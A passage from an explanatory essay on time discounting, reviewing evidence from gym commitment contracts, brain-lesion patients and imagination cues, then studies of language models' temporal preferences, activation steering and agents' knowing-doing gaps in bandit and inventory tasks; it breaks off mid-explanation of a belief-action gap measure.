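Carrera and colleagues tested some simpler explanations. Members who expected to visit often thought they were more likely to succeed with contracts to go more and less likely to succeed with contracts to go less, so they hadn't generally mistaken one for the other. Removing people who failed attention or comprehension checks reduced the take-up of contracts to go less only from 31% to 30%. Many members also accepted contracts that would have required them to change their habits, so they weren't just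 agreeing to what they would have done anyway.

The contracts made people exercise more. Some members received the contract for at least 12 visits at random, whether or not they had asked for it. It added 3.5 visits among those who had wanted it and 4.0 among those who hadn't. The prospect of losing $80 motivates almost anyone, so a successful commitment device doesn't show that the people who chose it understood themselves. According to the researchers' model, the contracts left those who took them up $8 to $19 worse off on average, partly because many missed the target and partly because they put off their visits and then crowded them into the final weeks.

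This result weakens the evidence from the one-off offers more than the evidence from the Indian workers, who had months of practice with their contracts and whose choices matched their response to payday. Carrera and colleagues also acknowledge that people may choose more carefully when the stakes are larger, as they were in the studies of Filipino savers and Indian workers. Of the gym members who took a contract to go more often, just over half refused the corresponding contract to go less, so confusion may not explain every member's choice. But these members showed no more sign than others of knowing they were present-biased.

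Carrera and colleagues had a better way of detecting such knowledge. Suppose a member expects to go 8 times and is offered an extra dollar for each visit. If she is happy with how often she goes, the offer is worth about $8 to her. If she would pay $9, she also values being pushed to go more often. Across the experiment, members valued an extra dollar per visit at about $1.20 more than their own attendance forecasts justified. They estimated that each extra dollar would add about 0.67 visits, so they were willing to pay roughly $1.80 for each additional visit it prompted.

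This measure is less vulnerable to mistakes, because people who value the reward too highly and people who value it too little cancel out in the average. Politeness is also an unlikely explanation, since the extra value was close to zero among members who didn't expect the reward to change how often they went. Before asking these questions, the researchers had shown a randomly chosen group of members their past attendance and told them that people at this gym tend to overestimate how often they will go. These members valued an extra dollar per visit at about $2 more than their forecasts justified, compared with $0.66 among members who received no such information. But Carrera and colleagues found that the information, which led members to expect less of themselves, also made them less willing to take the commitment contracts, which meant betting $80 on their own success.

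## Brain injury and the ability to imagine the future

If people discount the future because they imagine it only vaguely, someone who can't imagine it at all should take whatever reward is available today. Some people with brain injuries are close to this extreme. The hippocampus, a structure deep in each side of the brain, helps people recall what has happened to them. People who lose it on both sides usually can't describe their last birthday in any detail, and they have similar trouble describing the next one. Psychologists call the ability to imagine a specific event in one's own future "episodic future thinking."

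To show that the ability to imagine the future is separate from the weight people give it, researchers look for a double dissociation, a pair of injuries with opposite effects. One injury would remove a person's ability to imagine the future but leave their choices about future rewards normal. The other would leave imagination intact but make the person care much less about later rewards. Finding only one of these injuries wouldn't be enough, because the ability it damaged may be more fragile than the other. Finding both would make that explanation much less likely.

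Someone who can't imagine the future but chooses normally is evidence against the idea that impatience is poor forecasting. Only an injury with the opposite effect, impairing choice but sparing the ability to imagine the future, could produce a person who meets all three conditions.

### K.C.'s choices about money

In *Future decision-making without episodic mental time travel* (2011), Kwan, Craver and colleagues tested K.C., a man who had amnesia for his own past experiences and couldn't imagine future ones. He and 18 healthy men chose between money now and more money later. According to YFile, York University's news site, the immediate sums included $20, $50 and $200, and the later sums were $100 or $2,000, paid after a week to ten years.

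K.C.'s choices between immediate and later money varied with the amounts and the delays, and he discounted later money at a rate within the range of the healthy men. But he couldn't imagine what he would do with the money, or explain why he sometimes chose to wait for it. The study's senior author, Shayna Rosenbaum, explained that someone in his position might be expected to take the immediate money every time, or to wait every time.

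This result is hard to reconcile with the theory that noisy forecasts cause discounting. If K.C. had to picture a reward to value it, his estimates would have been nearly pure noise, and he should have placed almost no value on later money.

Other patients have made similar choices. In *Cueing the personal future to reduce discounting in intertemporal choice*, Kwan, Craver and colleagues (2015) compared six people with amnesia with 20 healthy people and found no detectable difference between the two groups' ordinary choices. In *How Do Lesion Studies Elucidate the Role of the Hippocampus*, a letter to the journal *Hippocampus*, Palombo, Keane and Verfaellie (2015) note that patients with this kind of damage consistently choose normally, both in their own laboratory and in the studies by Kwan's group.

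All these groups are small. Patt, Hunsberger and colleagues (2023), in *The Hippocampus Contributes to Temporal Discounting When Delays and Rewards Are Experienced*, calculated that a comparison of seven patients with 16 healthy people has a good chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least 1.3 standard deviations, which is very large. Patients could therefore be moderately more impatient than other people without these studies detecting it, but they can't be as impatient as people with no grasp of the future would be.

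### What people with amnesia still know about the future

K.C. still had some kinds of foresight. McCormick, Ciaramelli and colleagues (2018) report in *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, a review of brain injury studies, that people with hippocampal damage can still say where they live and which school they went to. Someone with this kind of knowledge can understand that a year is longer than a month and that $100 will still buy things next spring. The experimenters also told K.C. exactly how much he would get and when, so he had little left to predict.

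K.C.'s case is therefore clearer evidence that people can give weight to the future without imagining it than that they can do so without foresight. He may have understood "$2,000 in three years" without picturing it, much as a weather forecaster can predict a storm from a table of figures without picturing the rain.

There are at least two explanations for how he valued the money. O'Connell, Christakou and Chakrabarti (2015), in *The role of simulation in intertemporal choices*, suggest that people making such a choice only need to simulate the feeling of getting the reward, which they can do without constructing the whole scene. Patt and colleagues point out that people can answer hypothetical questions about money using preferences they already have. A man who learned long ago that it is worth waiting a month to double his money can apply that rule without imagining anything.

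To test the second explanation, Patt and colleagues designed a task in which old preferences would help little. Seven people with amnesia and 16 healthy people chose between seeing a photograph immediately, partly hidden behind black lines, and waiting up to 25 seconds for a clear view. They actually sat through the waits, and choosing the partly hidden version didn't shorten the session. For each delay, the computer adjusted how much of the photograph the lines covered until both options were about equally attractive.

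As the delay grew, the healthy participants settled for pictures with more of the image hidden. The patients were much less sensitive to the delay and often continued to wait. A clear view lost half its value at a delay of 25 seconds or less for 13 of the 16 healthy participants, but for only two of the seven patients. The two groups rated the photographs as equally pleasant, and the same patients made normal choices about a hypothetical $100.

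Three of the patients repeated a session several months later because their first answers were unreliable. One had preferred $1 now to $100 the next day. Including the original answers didn't change the main result, but the result needs to be replicated because the study had only seven patients.

Even when the injury did affect people's choices, it made them wait more, whereas weaker foresight should make them wait less. Patt and colleagues suggest that the hippocampus may help people combine their experience of a wait and a reward into a new value, and recall that value when they choose again. A patient who no longer remembers how tedious a 20-second wait was may have little reason to avoid another one.

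Some evidence links poor imagination to impatience. Palombo and colleagues cite several experiments in which rodents with hippocampal damage became more impatient. *Subjective Time in Dementia*, a critical review, reports that people with Alzheimer's disease or mild cognitive impairment tend to discount more steeply when their memory and future thinking are worse. But Alzheimer's disease damages much more than the hippocampus, so the spreading damage could cause both problems. Palombo and colleagues suggest that the rodent results differ because of the task, since animals have to learn about delays and rewards by experiencing them. Patt's experiment supports this idea but doesn't explain why the damage usually makes rodents impatient but made Patt's patients willing to wait.

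### Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex

The best candidate for the opposite injury is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the front of the brain. In 1994, Antoine Bechara and colleagues described patients with this damage as insensitive to future consequences. They tested them with a card game, now called the Iowa Gambling Task, in which some decks pay more per card but lose money in the long run because of occasional large penalties. Healthy players gradually learned to avoid these decks, but the patients kept choosing them.

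Their description fits the separation between foresight and motivation very well, but the game is a poor test of it. Players don't have to wait for anything. They also have to learn from experience what the decks do, so they may choose badly because they haven't worked out which decks are bad. Rosenbaum, Kwan and colleagues, in *No evidence of risk-taking or impulsive behaviour*, note that people with hippocampal amnesia also fail to develop a clear preference for the good decks, although they discount money normally. A person can therefore fail at the game without discounting the future steeply.

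Ciaramelli, De Luca and colleagues (2021), in *The role of ventromedial prefrontal cortex in reward valuation and future thinking*, tested discounting directly in 12 patients with this damage and 41 healthy people. The later reward was either small (€80 in Italy or $100 in Canada) or large (€1,500 or $2,000), and the delays ran from a week to ten years. All the money was hypothetical. For each reward and delay, participants first chose between the full amount later and half of it now. If someone preferred $2,000 in three years to $1,000 now, the next offer was $1,500 now. After six such choices, the researchers could estimate what the later reward was worth to that person.

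Ciaramelli and colleagues summarised each person's discounting as the area under a curve showing how the value of a reward falls with delay. An area of 1 means a reward keeps its full value after ten years, and an area near 0 means it loses nearly all its value almost at once. Healthy people averaged 0.39 for small rewards and 0.53 for large ones, so they were more patient when more money was at stake. The eight patients whose damage didn't extend to the side of the prefrontal cortex averaged 0.40 and 0.36, a difference that could be due to chance. Across all 12 patients, discounting was steeper than in healthy people for large rewards but not for small ones.

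If the injury reduced the weight of everything in the future, we would expect the patients to be unusually impatient about $100 as well. Ciaramelli and colleagues think instead that the damage makes it hard to tell how much more a large reward is worth, whenever it comes, so the prospect of $2,000 doesn't prompt the usual self-control. But earlier studies found steep discounting of sums close to $100 over delays of no more than a year. Healthy people may have discounted small rewards so heavily over ten years that the patients had less room to discount them more steeply.

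The study also had no comparison group with damage to other parts of the brain, so it can't show that this area was responsible. Su, Garvert and colleagues (2025) included such a group in *Dorsomedial and ventromedial prefrontal cortex lesions differentially impact social influence*. They studied 33 people with damage to the medial prefrontal cortex (which contains the ventromedial part), 17 with damage elsewhere in the brain, and 71 healthy people. Participants knew that one of their choices, picked at random, would determine a bonus payment, so they had a reason to answer honestly.

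People with medial prefrontal damage discounted future rewards more steeply than healthy people, but so did people with damage elsewhere in the brain. On the scale of Su and colleagues' model, the two injured groups exceeded the healthy group by 1.30 and 1.17. The evidence was about 3.3 to 1 in favour of no difference between the injured groups. Any brain injury may make people less patient, perhaps because it leaves them poorer or less sure of their future. Depression and apathy don't explain the result, since it remained when the researchers took both into account.

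Su and colleagues also compared brain scans point by point to see whether damage in any particular place was associated with steeper discounting. No area passed the threshold they had set to guard against chance findings. With a looser threshold, they found a link with a few tiny spots in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and the ventral striatum, a nearby area involved in reward. They found a similar link when they added the people with damage elsewhere. They call this analysis exploratory, and its results are too weak to establish that ventromedial damage in particular makes people discount the future more steeply.

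Some earlier studies found steeper discounting after ventromedial damage than after damage elsewhere, but at least one found no effect. Each study included fewer than ten patients with ventromedial damage. Su's patient group is much larger, but it also includes people whose damage is mostly in higher parts of the medial prefrontal cortex, which could hide an effect specific to the lower part.

### Patients who also imagine the future poorly

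Patients with ventromedial damage do not imagine the future normally. The double dissociation requires that they do, so it fails even if the damage does cause steep discounting. When Ciaramelli and colleagues asked such patients to describe future events, the patients gave about 10 specific details per event on average, compared with 23 for healthy people in the Italian sample and 28 in the Canadian one.

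So the first injury impairs imagination but mostly spares discounting, while the second may impair both. The second result could mean that the damaged brain area is involved in both, or that steep discounting is partly a result of poor imagination, although K.C.'s case shows that poor imagination isn't enough to cause it.

The two groups seem to have different problems with imagining. McCormick and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers asked patients to pick a single moment from a remembered event and describe it. Patients with ventromedial damage gave as much detail as healthy people, but patients with hippocampal damage could not. Ciaramelli and colleagues report the same result for future events. They suggest that the ventromedial area starts the process by bringing up general knowledge about oneself and what such events are usually like, and that the hippocampus then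 assembles the details into a scene. A patient with ventromedial damage could still picture her sister's wedding next June if someone mentioned it, but she might not think of it while deciding whether to save.

That would be a failure of attention, as when a traveller books a flight without thinking of his passport. Ciaramelli and colleagues' experiment also provides a rough test of this idea. At least a month after the first session, participants made the same choices again, but before each set they spent 10 to 15 seconds imagining a personal event as far in the future as the later reward. They had chosen the events in advance, and a short label for the event stayed on the screen while they decided.

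Both groups became more patient, with the area under the curve rising by an average of 0.26 in healthy people and 0.17 in patients. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and Ciaramelli and colleagues conclude that the patients benefited normally from the cues. But the evidence that the two groups benefited equally is very weak. They calculate that the data are only about 1.4 times as likely if the groups benefit equally as if they don't.

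If the patients had discounted steeply only because the future didn't come to mind, the cues should have brought them closer to the healthy group. They didn't, and the gap may even have grown. This suggests that these patients valued later rewards less even when they were thinking about the future. The evidence is far from conclusive, because some patients may have spent less time imagining the events, and nobody recorded how vividly they pictured them. The cues also made the patients' choices more erratic, so they more often placed a higher value on a reward after a longer delay than after a shorter one.

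People without brain damage may provide a clearer example of intact imagination alongside steep discounting. *The Role of Prospection in Steep Temporal Reward Discounting in Gambling Addiction* compared pathological gamblers with healthy people. The gamblers described future events in as much detail as the healthy people. Pathological gambling and depression were both associated with steeper discounting, but the ability to imagine the future didn't predict how much someone discounted.

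This comes closer to meeting the three conditions but leaves gaps. Someone who can describe a future holiday in detail may still fail to predict what a debt will do to them, and a gambler who can imagine the future when an interviewer asks may not do so when choosing. Gambling could also cause the impatience, since someone in debt has good reason to want money now.

### How imagining the future changes choices

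The cues in Ciaramelli's experiment come from research on healthy people. In a 2010 study by Jan Peters and Christian Büchel, participants chose between money now and money later while seeing a reminder of something they had planned for about the time the later money would arrive. A person offered €35 in 45 days might see a label for a trip planned for that week. People chose the later money more often with these reminders, and the effect was larger when they imagined the events more vividly.

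The effect can be large. Among Ciaramelli's healthy participants, the average area rose by 0.26, from roughly 0.33 to 0.59. But the session with cues always came second, so practice may have contributed. After spending 15 seconds picturing a pleasant event next year, participants could also have easily guessed which answer the exercise was meant to encourage. The money was hypothetical too, so they gave up nothing by choosing to wait.

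Thinking vividly about an event doesn't seem to be enough to make people more patient; it seems to matter that the event is in the future. *A fragile effect* (Duff, Olsen and colleagues, 2024) reports three experiments on whether recalling past events also makes people more patient. In the first, it did by one measure of discounting but not by another. In the second, people who recalled specific memories were no more patient than people who counted, and there was no benefit in the third either.

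It is less clear whether the imagined event has to be detailed, and results from studies of amnesia conflict. Kwan's group found that cues made most of their patients more willing to wait for a larger reward, even though many of them did badly on a test of imagining the future. Palombo's group found no such change in theirs. The patients were similar, but the cues differed. Kwan's group used calendars and day planners to remind people of real plans, such as a granddaughter's birthday party in a month. Palombo's group asked people to imagine something invented, such as spending $54 at a bar in a month.

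A patient who can't picture the party may still know that it is coming, who will be there and that she'll want to bring a present. She has much less knowledge of this kind about an invented evening at a bar. Kwan's group suggests that such knowledge helped their patients, but they didn't ask the patients what they were thinking. Palombo's group did ask, and their patients described specific events, though with very little detail. Among their healthy participants, those who described more sights and sounds also changed their choices more.

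These results leave several possible explanations for why the cues work, and each explanation has different implications for the separation between foresight and motivation. Picturing an event may give people a more accurate idea of what the later money will be worth to them. If so, the cue improves their foresight, and some of their earlier impatience was poor forecasting. The cue may instead simply draw their attention to the future, which would mean that they weren't fully considering it before. Ciaramelli and colleagues doubt that attention is the whole explanation, because a shift of attention should help amnesic patients consistently, and the cues don't.

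The cues could also change the weight itself, by making a later reward more attractive without telling people anything new about it. *Concreteness and emotional valence of episodic future thinking (EFT)* found that how concrete an imagined event is and how pleasant it is have separate effects on choices. A wedding next June makes June more appealing without making $100 in June any larger or more certain, so if the cues worked only by making forecasts clearer, it isn't obvious why the pleasantness of an unrelated event should matter.

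O'Connell and colleagues suggest that people value a delayed reward partly by empathizing with their future self, much as they would with another person, and that they empathize less with a self who seems distant. They cite an experiment in which people became more willing to wait for money after seeing photographs of themselves altered to look older. The photographs didn't improve anyone's forecast of what the money could buy, but they may have made people care more about the person who would spend it. They may also have reminded people that they would grow old.

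Brain scans link imagining a future pleasure and deciding how much it is worth to the same area that Ciaramelli and Su studied. In another experiment that O'Connell and colleagues describe, researchers scanned people's brains while they imagined pleasant events in the present or future. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex was less active for the future events, and people who showed a smaller drop made more patient choices a week later. If the same part of the brain helps with both processes, damage there will rarely affect only one, and it may be hard to find an injury that removes the weight people give to the future but spares their foresight.

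K.C. could weigh future money normally without being able to picture it, so the two abilities are separable at least in that sense, but in healthy people they are connected. The cue effect also makes ordinary experiments with money harder to interpret. If 15 seconds of imagining can change people's choices this much, participants who see "$2,000 in three years" on a screen may read the amount without thinking about what it would mean for them. The experiments with Greek letters avoid more of this problem, because participants had just done ten rounds of the work they were about to postpone.

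## What language models choose and whether they act on what they know

Language models, the systems behind chatbots and most AI agents, can take the same tests of patience that economists give to people. One common test is the Kirby questionnaire, a list of 27 choices between a smaller sum of money today and a larger sum later. Researchers use the answers to estimate k, the steepness of the hyperbolic discount function, with delays measured in days.

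*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) compared models' answers with those of a human group. The humans' discount rate, k, was about 0.013, while the models' was below 0.005, or 3 to 8 times lower. A person with a k of 0.013 values $100 in a year at about $17 today. With a k 3 to 8 times lower, that $100 is worth $39 to $63 today.

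*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) reports similar results for seven recent models, each of which took the questionnaire 30 times in each condition. Their median k ranged from 0.0003 to 0.006. If these values are extended to a year, $100 due then is worth about $90 now to the most patient model and $31 to the least patient. A k of 0.0003 implies interest of about 11% over a year, so a model could produce it just by comparing the two sums at a plausible interest rate. Such answers, like those of people who can save and borrow, may reflect sound financial reasoning rather than patience.

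In *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?* (2023), GPT-4 looked fairly impatient. It valued a dollar received in a year at 31 to 37 cents, depending on the language of the question, and was slightly less patient in languages whose grammar requires speakers to mark the future. When it reasoned step by step before answering, the value rose to 40 to 45 cents. Rios-Sialer and colleagues found that reasoning also made a model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) more patient, but made one with 4 billion more present-biased.

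The answers also depend on details that shouldn't matter. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, wording that put the models under pressure raised k 2.8-fold, but almost all of the increase occurred in four of the seven models. A stressful scenario that never mentioned pressure raised k 1.4-fold, but this effect disappeared when the researchers excluded runs in which a model answered every question with the same letter. The surrounding conversation affected the answers more than any wording did, and models tended to treat a repeated question as a request for a different answer.

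k means little unless a model chooses the later sum more often when it is larger and less often when the delay is longer. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found no such pattern in most of the models it tested, including several that reason at length before answering. A researcher can still calculate k from irregular answers, but the result doesn't describe a stable preference.

Even consistent answers to the Kirby questionnaire couldn't distinguish present bias from steep discounting, because the smaller sum is always available today. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) describes a more suitable test, which looks for a preference reversal. The model chooses between the same two rewards twice, first with the smaller one available now and then with both far in the future.

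### An investment that pays too late

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also tested whether models can use a deadline. They offered each model a choice between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum, up to $500,000, in ten years, and set a date by which the investment had to pay out. When the deadline was one to five years away, only the six-month option could pay out in time.

Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small 4-billion-parameter model, chose the ten-year option 47–53% of the time. This split came from the order of the options rather than from uncertainty about which to pick, and changing the size of the reward had almost no effect. Of the 30 models tested, only frontier models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and the Claude family chose correctly 95–100% of the time. The smaller Claude models did so with a simple either-or rule that failed when the deadline was further away.

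An agent that cared only about the next year would take the six-month option every time, so the small model's mistake can't be a sign of short-sightedness. A model that chooses money it can't receive in time has either failed to work out what will happen or ignored the deadline, so it fails the first or second condition. Since a short-sighted agent would also get a perfect score, the frontier models' high scores show that they can apply a deadline but not that they are patient.

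The small model nevertheless contained information about time. Rios-Sialer and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations (the numbers it computes at each layer as it processes text). The probe told short-term from long-term options with 99.2% accuracy. Time horizons from seconds to centuries also formed clusters in the right order. Where the user's message ends and the model's reply begins, this detailed information was reduced to a preference for the short or the long term.

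Rios-Sialer and colleagues describe this as rich internal information with weak influence on behaviour. It only superficially resembles a person who knows about a consequence and isn't moved by it, because a model can register that an option takes ten years without working out that ten years is later than the deadline. The researchers could also read an unrelated property, how reliable a chain of reasoning had been so far, from many of the same layers with over 95% accuracy. Activations seem to contain a lot of information that a model doesn't use for its choice.

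### Changing the answers

A prompt can make some models more or less patient. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) measured how much a model's choices change between a prompt that emphasises the future and one that emphasises the present. They call this difference the "Manipulability of Time Orientation". DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini, two models built for reasoning, chose the later options when the prompt emphasised the future. But they only partly adjusted their choices to the identity or location of the person they were deciding for.

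People's choices also shift when they spend a few seconds imagining the future, so models' sensitivity to the prompt doesn't prove that they lack time preferences. But it does mean that a measurement of a model's patience applies only to the prompt used.

Researchers can also change the answers by editing the activations directly. In *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Mráz and Shenk (2026) used 400 questions with a short-term and a long-term answer, such as what a team can deliver in the next 30 days and what position it wants in 10 years. They averaged Qwen3-32B's activations over each kind of answer and took the difference between the two averages. Adding this difference to the model's activations while it ran pushed it towards the long term, and subtracting it pushed the model towards the short term.

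They then asked the model whether a user should take one sum now or another after a delay of one hour to ten years. Without any editing, the model was indifferent, on average, when the later sum was 2.67 times as large. The strongest push towards the short term raised this figure to 8.34, and the strongest push towards the long term lowered it to 1.12. At a ten-year delay, the two figures differed by a factor of more than 56. The real difference may be greater, because after the short-term push the model always chose the immediate sum at that delay, even when the later one was 100 times as large.

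These were large edits, but random edits of the same size had smaller and less consistent effects. The training questions weren't about choosing between sums of money, so the edit changed something fairly general. But what it changed may not have been a preference about time. Mráz and Shenk note that long-term answers also tend to be more abstract and more concerned with prevention, and short-term answers more urgent and practical.

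They also tested the edits on TravelPlanner, a set of tasks in which the model plans a trip of several days. A moderate push towards the long term made its plans pass more common-sense checks, and a push towards the short term made them pass fewer. The strongest push towards the long term also made the plans worse, probably because it disrupted the model's writing in general. If the long-term edit changed how much weight the model gives to later outcomes, then that weight and planning ability are partly connected in this model. But the edit may just have made the model more systematic, which would improve its plans without changing what it values.

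### What hypothetical money says about an agent at work

A model asked about receiving money in 365 days only reads about the delay. It doesn't wait, and it never gets the money. In the experiment with hidden photographs, people with amnesia made normal choices about a hypothetical $100 but were unusually willing to wait when they had to sit through the delay. People's choices about cash also didn't predict whether they would postpone work in the Greek letters experiment. There is even less reason to expect a model's answers about dollars to predict how it will treat a delayed downside in its own task.

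It is also unclear whose preferences the answers express. Mráz and Shenk's model was advising a user, and advice may not match what the adviser would choose, as when a doctor who smokes gives good advice about cigarettes. A model asked to choose for itself may repeat advice from its training text or predict the answer a typical person would give.

A questionnaire can show how a model would advise someone about savings or a pension, and whether that advice changes with the wording. Recent results are also evidence against the idea that models simply copied the impatience people show in these tests. But an agent at work faces different choices, such as whether to spend ten minutes testing a program now to avoid an error much later in the project. If models with a higher k also skipped such tests more often, researchers would have some reason to treat k as a measure of motivation.

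### Buttons the model doesn't press

In other studies, agents write out their reasoning before acting in a task, so that researchers can compare the reasoning with the action. Failing to take the action that the reasoning supports is called the knowing-doing gap. At first sight, an agent with this gap is much like the smoker who knows the risks and lights another cigarette.

The best-known measurement comes from Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*. They told Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma2 model that it was in a room with several coloured buttons and could press 50 times. Each button gave random rewards that varied around its own average. This is a bandit task, named after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine. The model has to decide when to press the best button so far and when to try others that might be better.

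The researchers asked the model to use UCB (upper confidence bound), a standard method that gives each button a score. In its usual form, the score is

average reward + √(2 ln t / n),

where t is the number of presses so far and n is how often the agent has pressed that button. The second part is a bonus for buttons about which the agent knows little. Suppose that after 11 presses the green button has paid 0.5 on average over ten presses, and the blue one paid 0.3 on its only press. Green scores about 1.2 and blue about 2.5, so the method recommends blue. A button that the agent has never pressed comes before both.

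Schmied and colleagues counted the reasoning as correct if the model's calculation ranked the correct button first, which it did 87% of the time. They called an action optimal if the model then pressed that button, and greedy if it pressed the button with the highest score among those it had already tried. When the reasoning was correct, 64% of the actions were greedy and about 24% were optimal. The paper also gives 58% for greedy actions, apparently their share of all decisions, including those with incorrect reasoning.

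If the highest-scoring button the model has tried isn't the highest-scoring one overall, the one that is must be a button it has never pressed. So these greedy actions are failures to explore. The model showed the same tendency when it wasn't told to use UCB. With ten buttons, the 27-billion-parameter model tried only about 65% of them, and hardly any new ones after the first ten presses.

The second condition is largely met here, because the model wrote down the scores just before it acted. It is less clear whether the first is met, because the model followed a recipe for choosing a button and could do the arithmetic correctly without predicting how much an extra press would earn it later.

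The third condition is harder still. Exploring often lowers the next reward and raises later ones, so an agent that cared only about its next reward would be greedy. But an agent that cared even slightly about later rewards would often explore. Suppose a familiar button always gives 0.5, and a new one is equally likely to be a button that always gives 0 or one that always gives 0.8. With 11 presses left, an agent that tries the new button expects 0.4 on this press. It expects 0.65 on each of the next ten, because it can go back to the old button if the new one gives nothing. If it gives those ten presses a weight of w, trying the new button is worth 0.4 + 6.5w and staying with the old one is worth 0.5 + 5w, so it explores whenever w is above about 0.07. Present bias of the size found in people, with a β of about 0.9, would hardly affect this choice.

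A perfectly patient agent can also be greedy. With 20 buttons and only 50 presses, exploration takes up much of the game, and the larger Gemma2 models lost less reward than UCB did. Schmied and colleagues attribute this to the short game. *When Greedy Wins* (Chen et al., 2026) found that agents trained to imitate UCB came to outperform it by exploiting known options more. A greedy press may therefore be a reasonable way to earn more in total, even if it departs from the method the model was told to use.

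Gemma2 2B, the smallest model in the study, had a different problem. After seeing a history in which one action occurred many times, it usually repeated that action even when the reward was low. It seems to have been copying the most frequent word in its prompt, although someone who saw only its choices might think it was satisfied with a small immediate reward. The 27-billion-parameter model mostly avoided this repetition.

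Schmied and colleagues reduced the gap in several ways. Performance improved greatly when the agent began by trying every button. Training smaller models on the rewards they earned also made those models explore more, and adding a bonus for each new button during this training raised the share of buttons tried from 50% to 70%. These changes would also help an agent that cared only about its next reward, since trying every button at the start removes the need to choose exploration and the bonus comes immediately. Their success therefore doesn't show why the models explored too little.

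*Why Reasoning Fails To Plan* (2026) argues that reasoning one step at a time leads an agent to choose whatever looks best at the current step. This is good enough for short tasks, but in long ones early actions have to account for delayed consequences. Such an agent overlooks the later outcome or never works it out, so it fails the first or second condition, and the explanation doesn't depend on the agent giving that outcome low weight.

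### The right diagnosis and the wrong order

Delayed consequences arise more naturally in *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026), a simulated business in which an agent orders stock for an electronics importer for 26 weeks. Six problems can occur that the agent can't observe directly, including a blocked port, a failing supplier and a sudden change in demand. Each week, the agent sees imperfect signs of these problems, such as how long ships are waiting to dock, and must write down its reasons before placing an order.

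A unit sent by sea normally costs $4 and takes three weeks, while a unit sent by air costs $15 and takes one week. The importer pays $20 for each unit a customer wants that it doesn't have, and $1 a week for each unit in stock or in transit.

Deb and Krishnan compared each agent with two simpler programs. One ignores all the signs of trouble and orders enough each week to bring its stock, including goods on the way, up to about 93 units. The other sees exactly what the agent sees, calculates how likely each hidden problem is, and picks the cheapest order across about 200 simulated futures. The skill score is

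(cost of the simple rule − cost of the agent) / (cost of the simple rule − cost of the calculating program).

In one run, the simple rule cost $9,101, the calculating program $6,932 and Claude Sonnet 5 $8,539. Compared with the simple rule, Claude therefore saved $562 of a possible $2,169, a score of 0.26. An agent that scores below 0 would have done better to ignore the signs.

Four models each played the same 50 scenarios. A second language model read the weekly explanations and recorded which problems each agent had named.

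| Model | Hidden problems named | Average delay in naming them | Average skill score | Scenarios in which it beat the simple rule | Correctly diagnosed weeks in which stock ran out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.42 weeks | 0.49 | 40 of 50 | 34% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.40 weeks | 0.62 | 42 of 50 | 26% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | 0.32 weeks | −0.23 | 28 of 50 | 26% |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | 0.32 weeks | −0.13 | 21 of 50 | 24% |

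The models were almost equally good at noticing problems, but their costs differed greatly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.5 did worse on average than a rule with no way of detecting problems, even though they named problems slightly sooner than the other two models. Deb and Krishnan conclude that the weakness is in control, meaning choosing a suitable response.

The last column is less informative than it looks. All four models ran out of stock more often in the weeks they had diagnosed correctly than in the troubled weeks they had missed, probably because the worst problems are the easiest to notice and the most likely to cause shortages. A shortage may also result from an order the agent placed several weeks earlier, before there was anything to diagnose.

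An agent can name a problem and then order too little because it mispredicts the problem's effects, even if it cares about next month. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 noticed that the port was congested and cut back its orders. Several weeks later, it had no stock left but still ordered nothing, because it counted the 104 units in transit as enough to meet demand. Many of those units were stuck behind the congestion it had noticed. Claude wrongly predicted the consequence of a problem it had correctly diagnosed, so this run fails the first condition.

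An agent would also have to discount future costs very heavily for discounting to explain a missing order. A unit sent by sea costs $4 now and about $3 more while it travels, and it saves $20 if it prevents a shortage. The agent would prefer not to order only if it gave costs three weeks away less than about a quarter of their full weight.

Many of the expensive mistakes went the other way. When a canal closed for two weeks, DeepSeek-V4-Pro fixed its freight rate for four weeks, sent goods by air and ordered 80 more units, although 117 were already on the way and customers wanted about 20 a week. It was still paying for freight and storage after the canal reopened. In each of the nine scenarios where Claude Sonnet 5 did worse than the simple rule, it spent more on air freight than the amount by which it fell short.

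An agent that gave later losses little weight wouldn't buy so much protection. Paying $15 for air freight today prevents a $20 loss next week. An agent with a β of 0.7 would count that loss as only $14, so it wouldn't pay. The models that overspent must have given next week's losses considerable weight or overestimated the chance of a shortage. GPT-5.4 more often did too little. In 87% of the scenarios with a sharp rise in freight prices, it never fixed its rate, although it mentioned such rises in its explanations. It may have given later losses little weight, but it may also have failed to work out when fixing the rate was worthwhile.

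These results come from one run of each model in each scenario. The calculating program knew how likely each problem was to start and stop, while the models had only a verbal description. A model with the same values but better information might have ordered differently.

### A gap that leaves preferences out

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate what an agent believes, what it prefers and how it selects an action. They studied OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b in a small grid maze, where the model had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. At each step the model saw the whole grid and chose to move left, right, up or down. The main analysis covers 3,194 decisions.

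The researchers used probes to estimate from the model's activations where it "believed" it was, and whether it had the key and the door was open. They estimated its preferences by inverse reinforcement learning, a method that looks for the values that would best explain an agent's choices. The result is a function g, which gives the value of each possible position. The belief-action gap is then

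R = max_b E[g(s_b)] − E[g(s_a)].

Here a is the move the agent made, b is any of the four moves, and s_a and s_b are the positions those moves lead to. E is an average over possible current positions, weighted by how likely the agent believes each one is. The gap is the value the agent lost by not making the best move according to its estimated beliefs and preferences.

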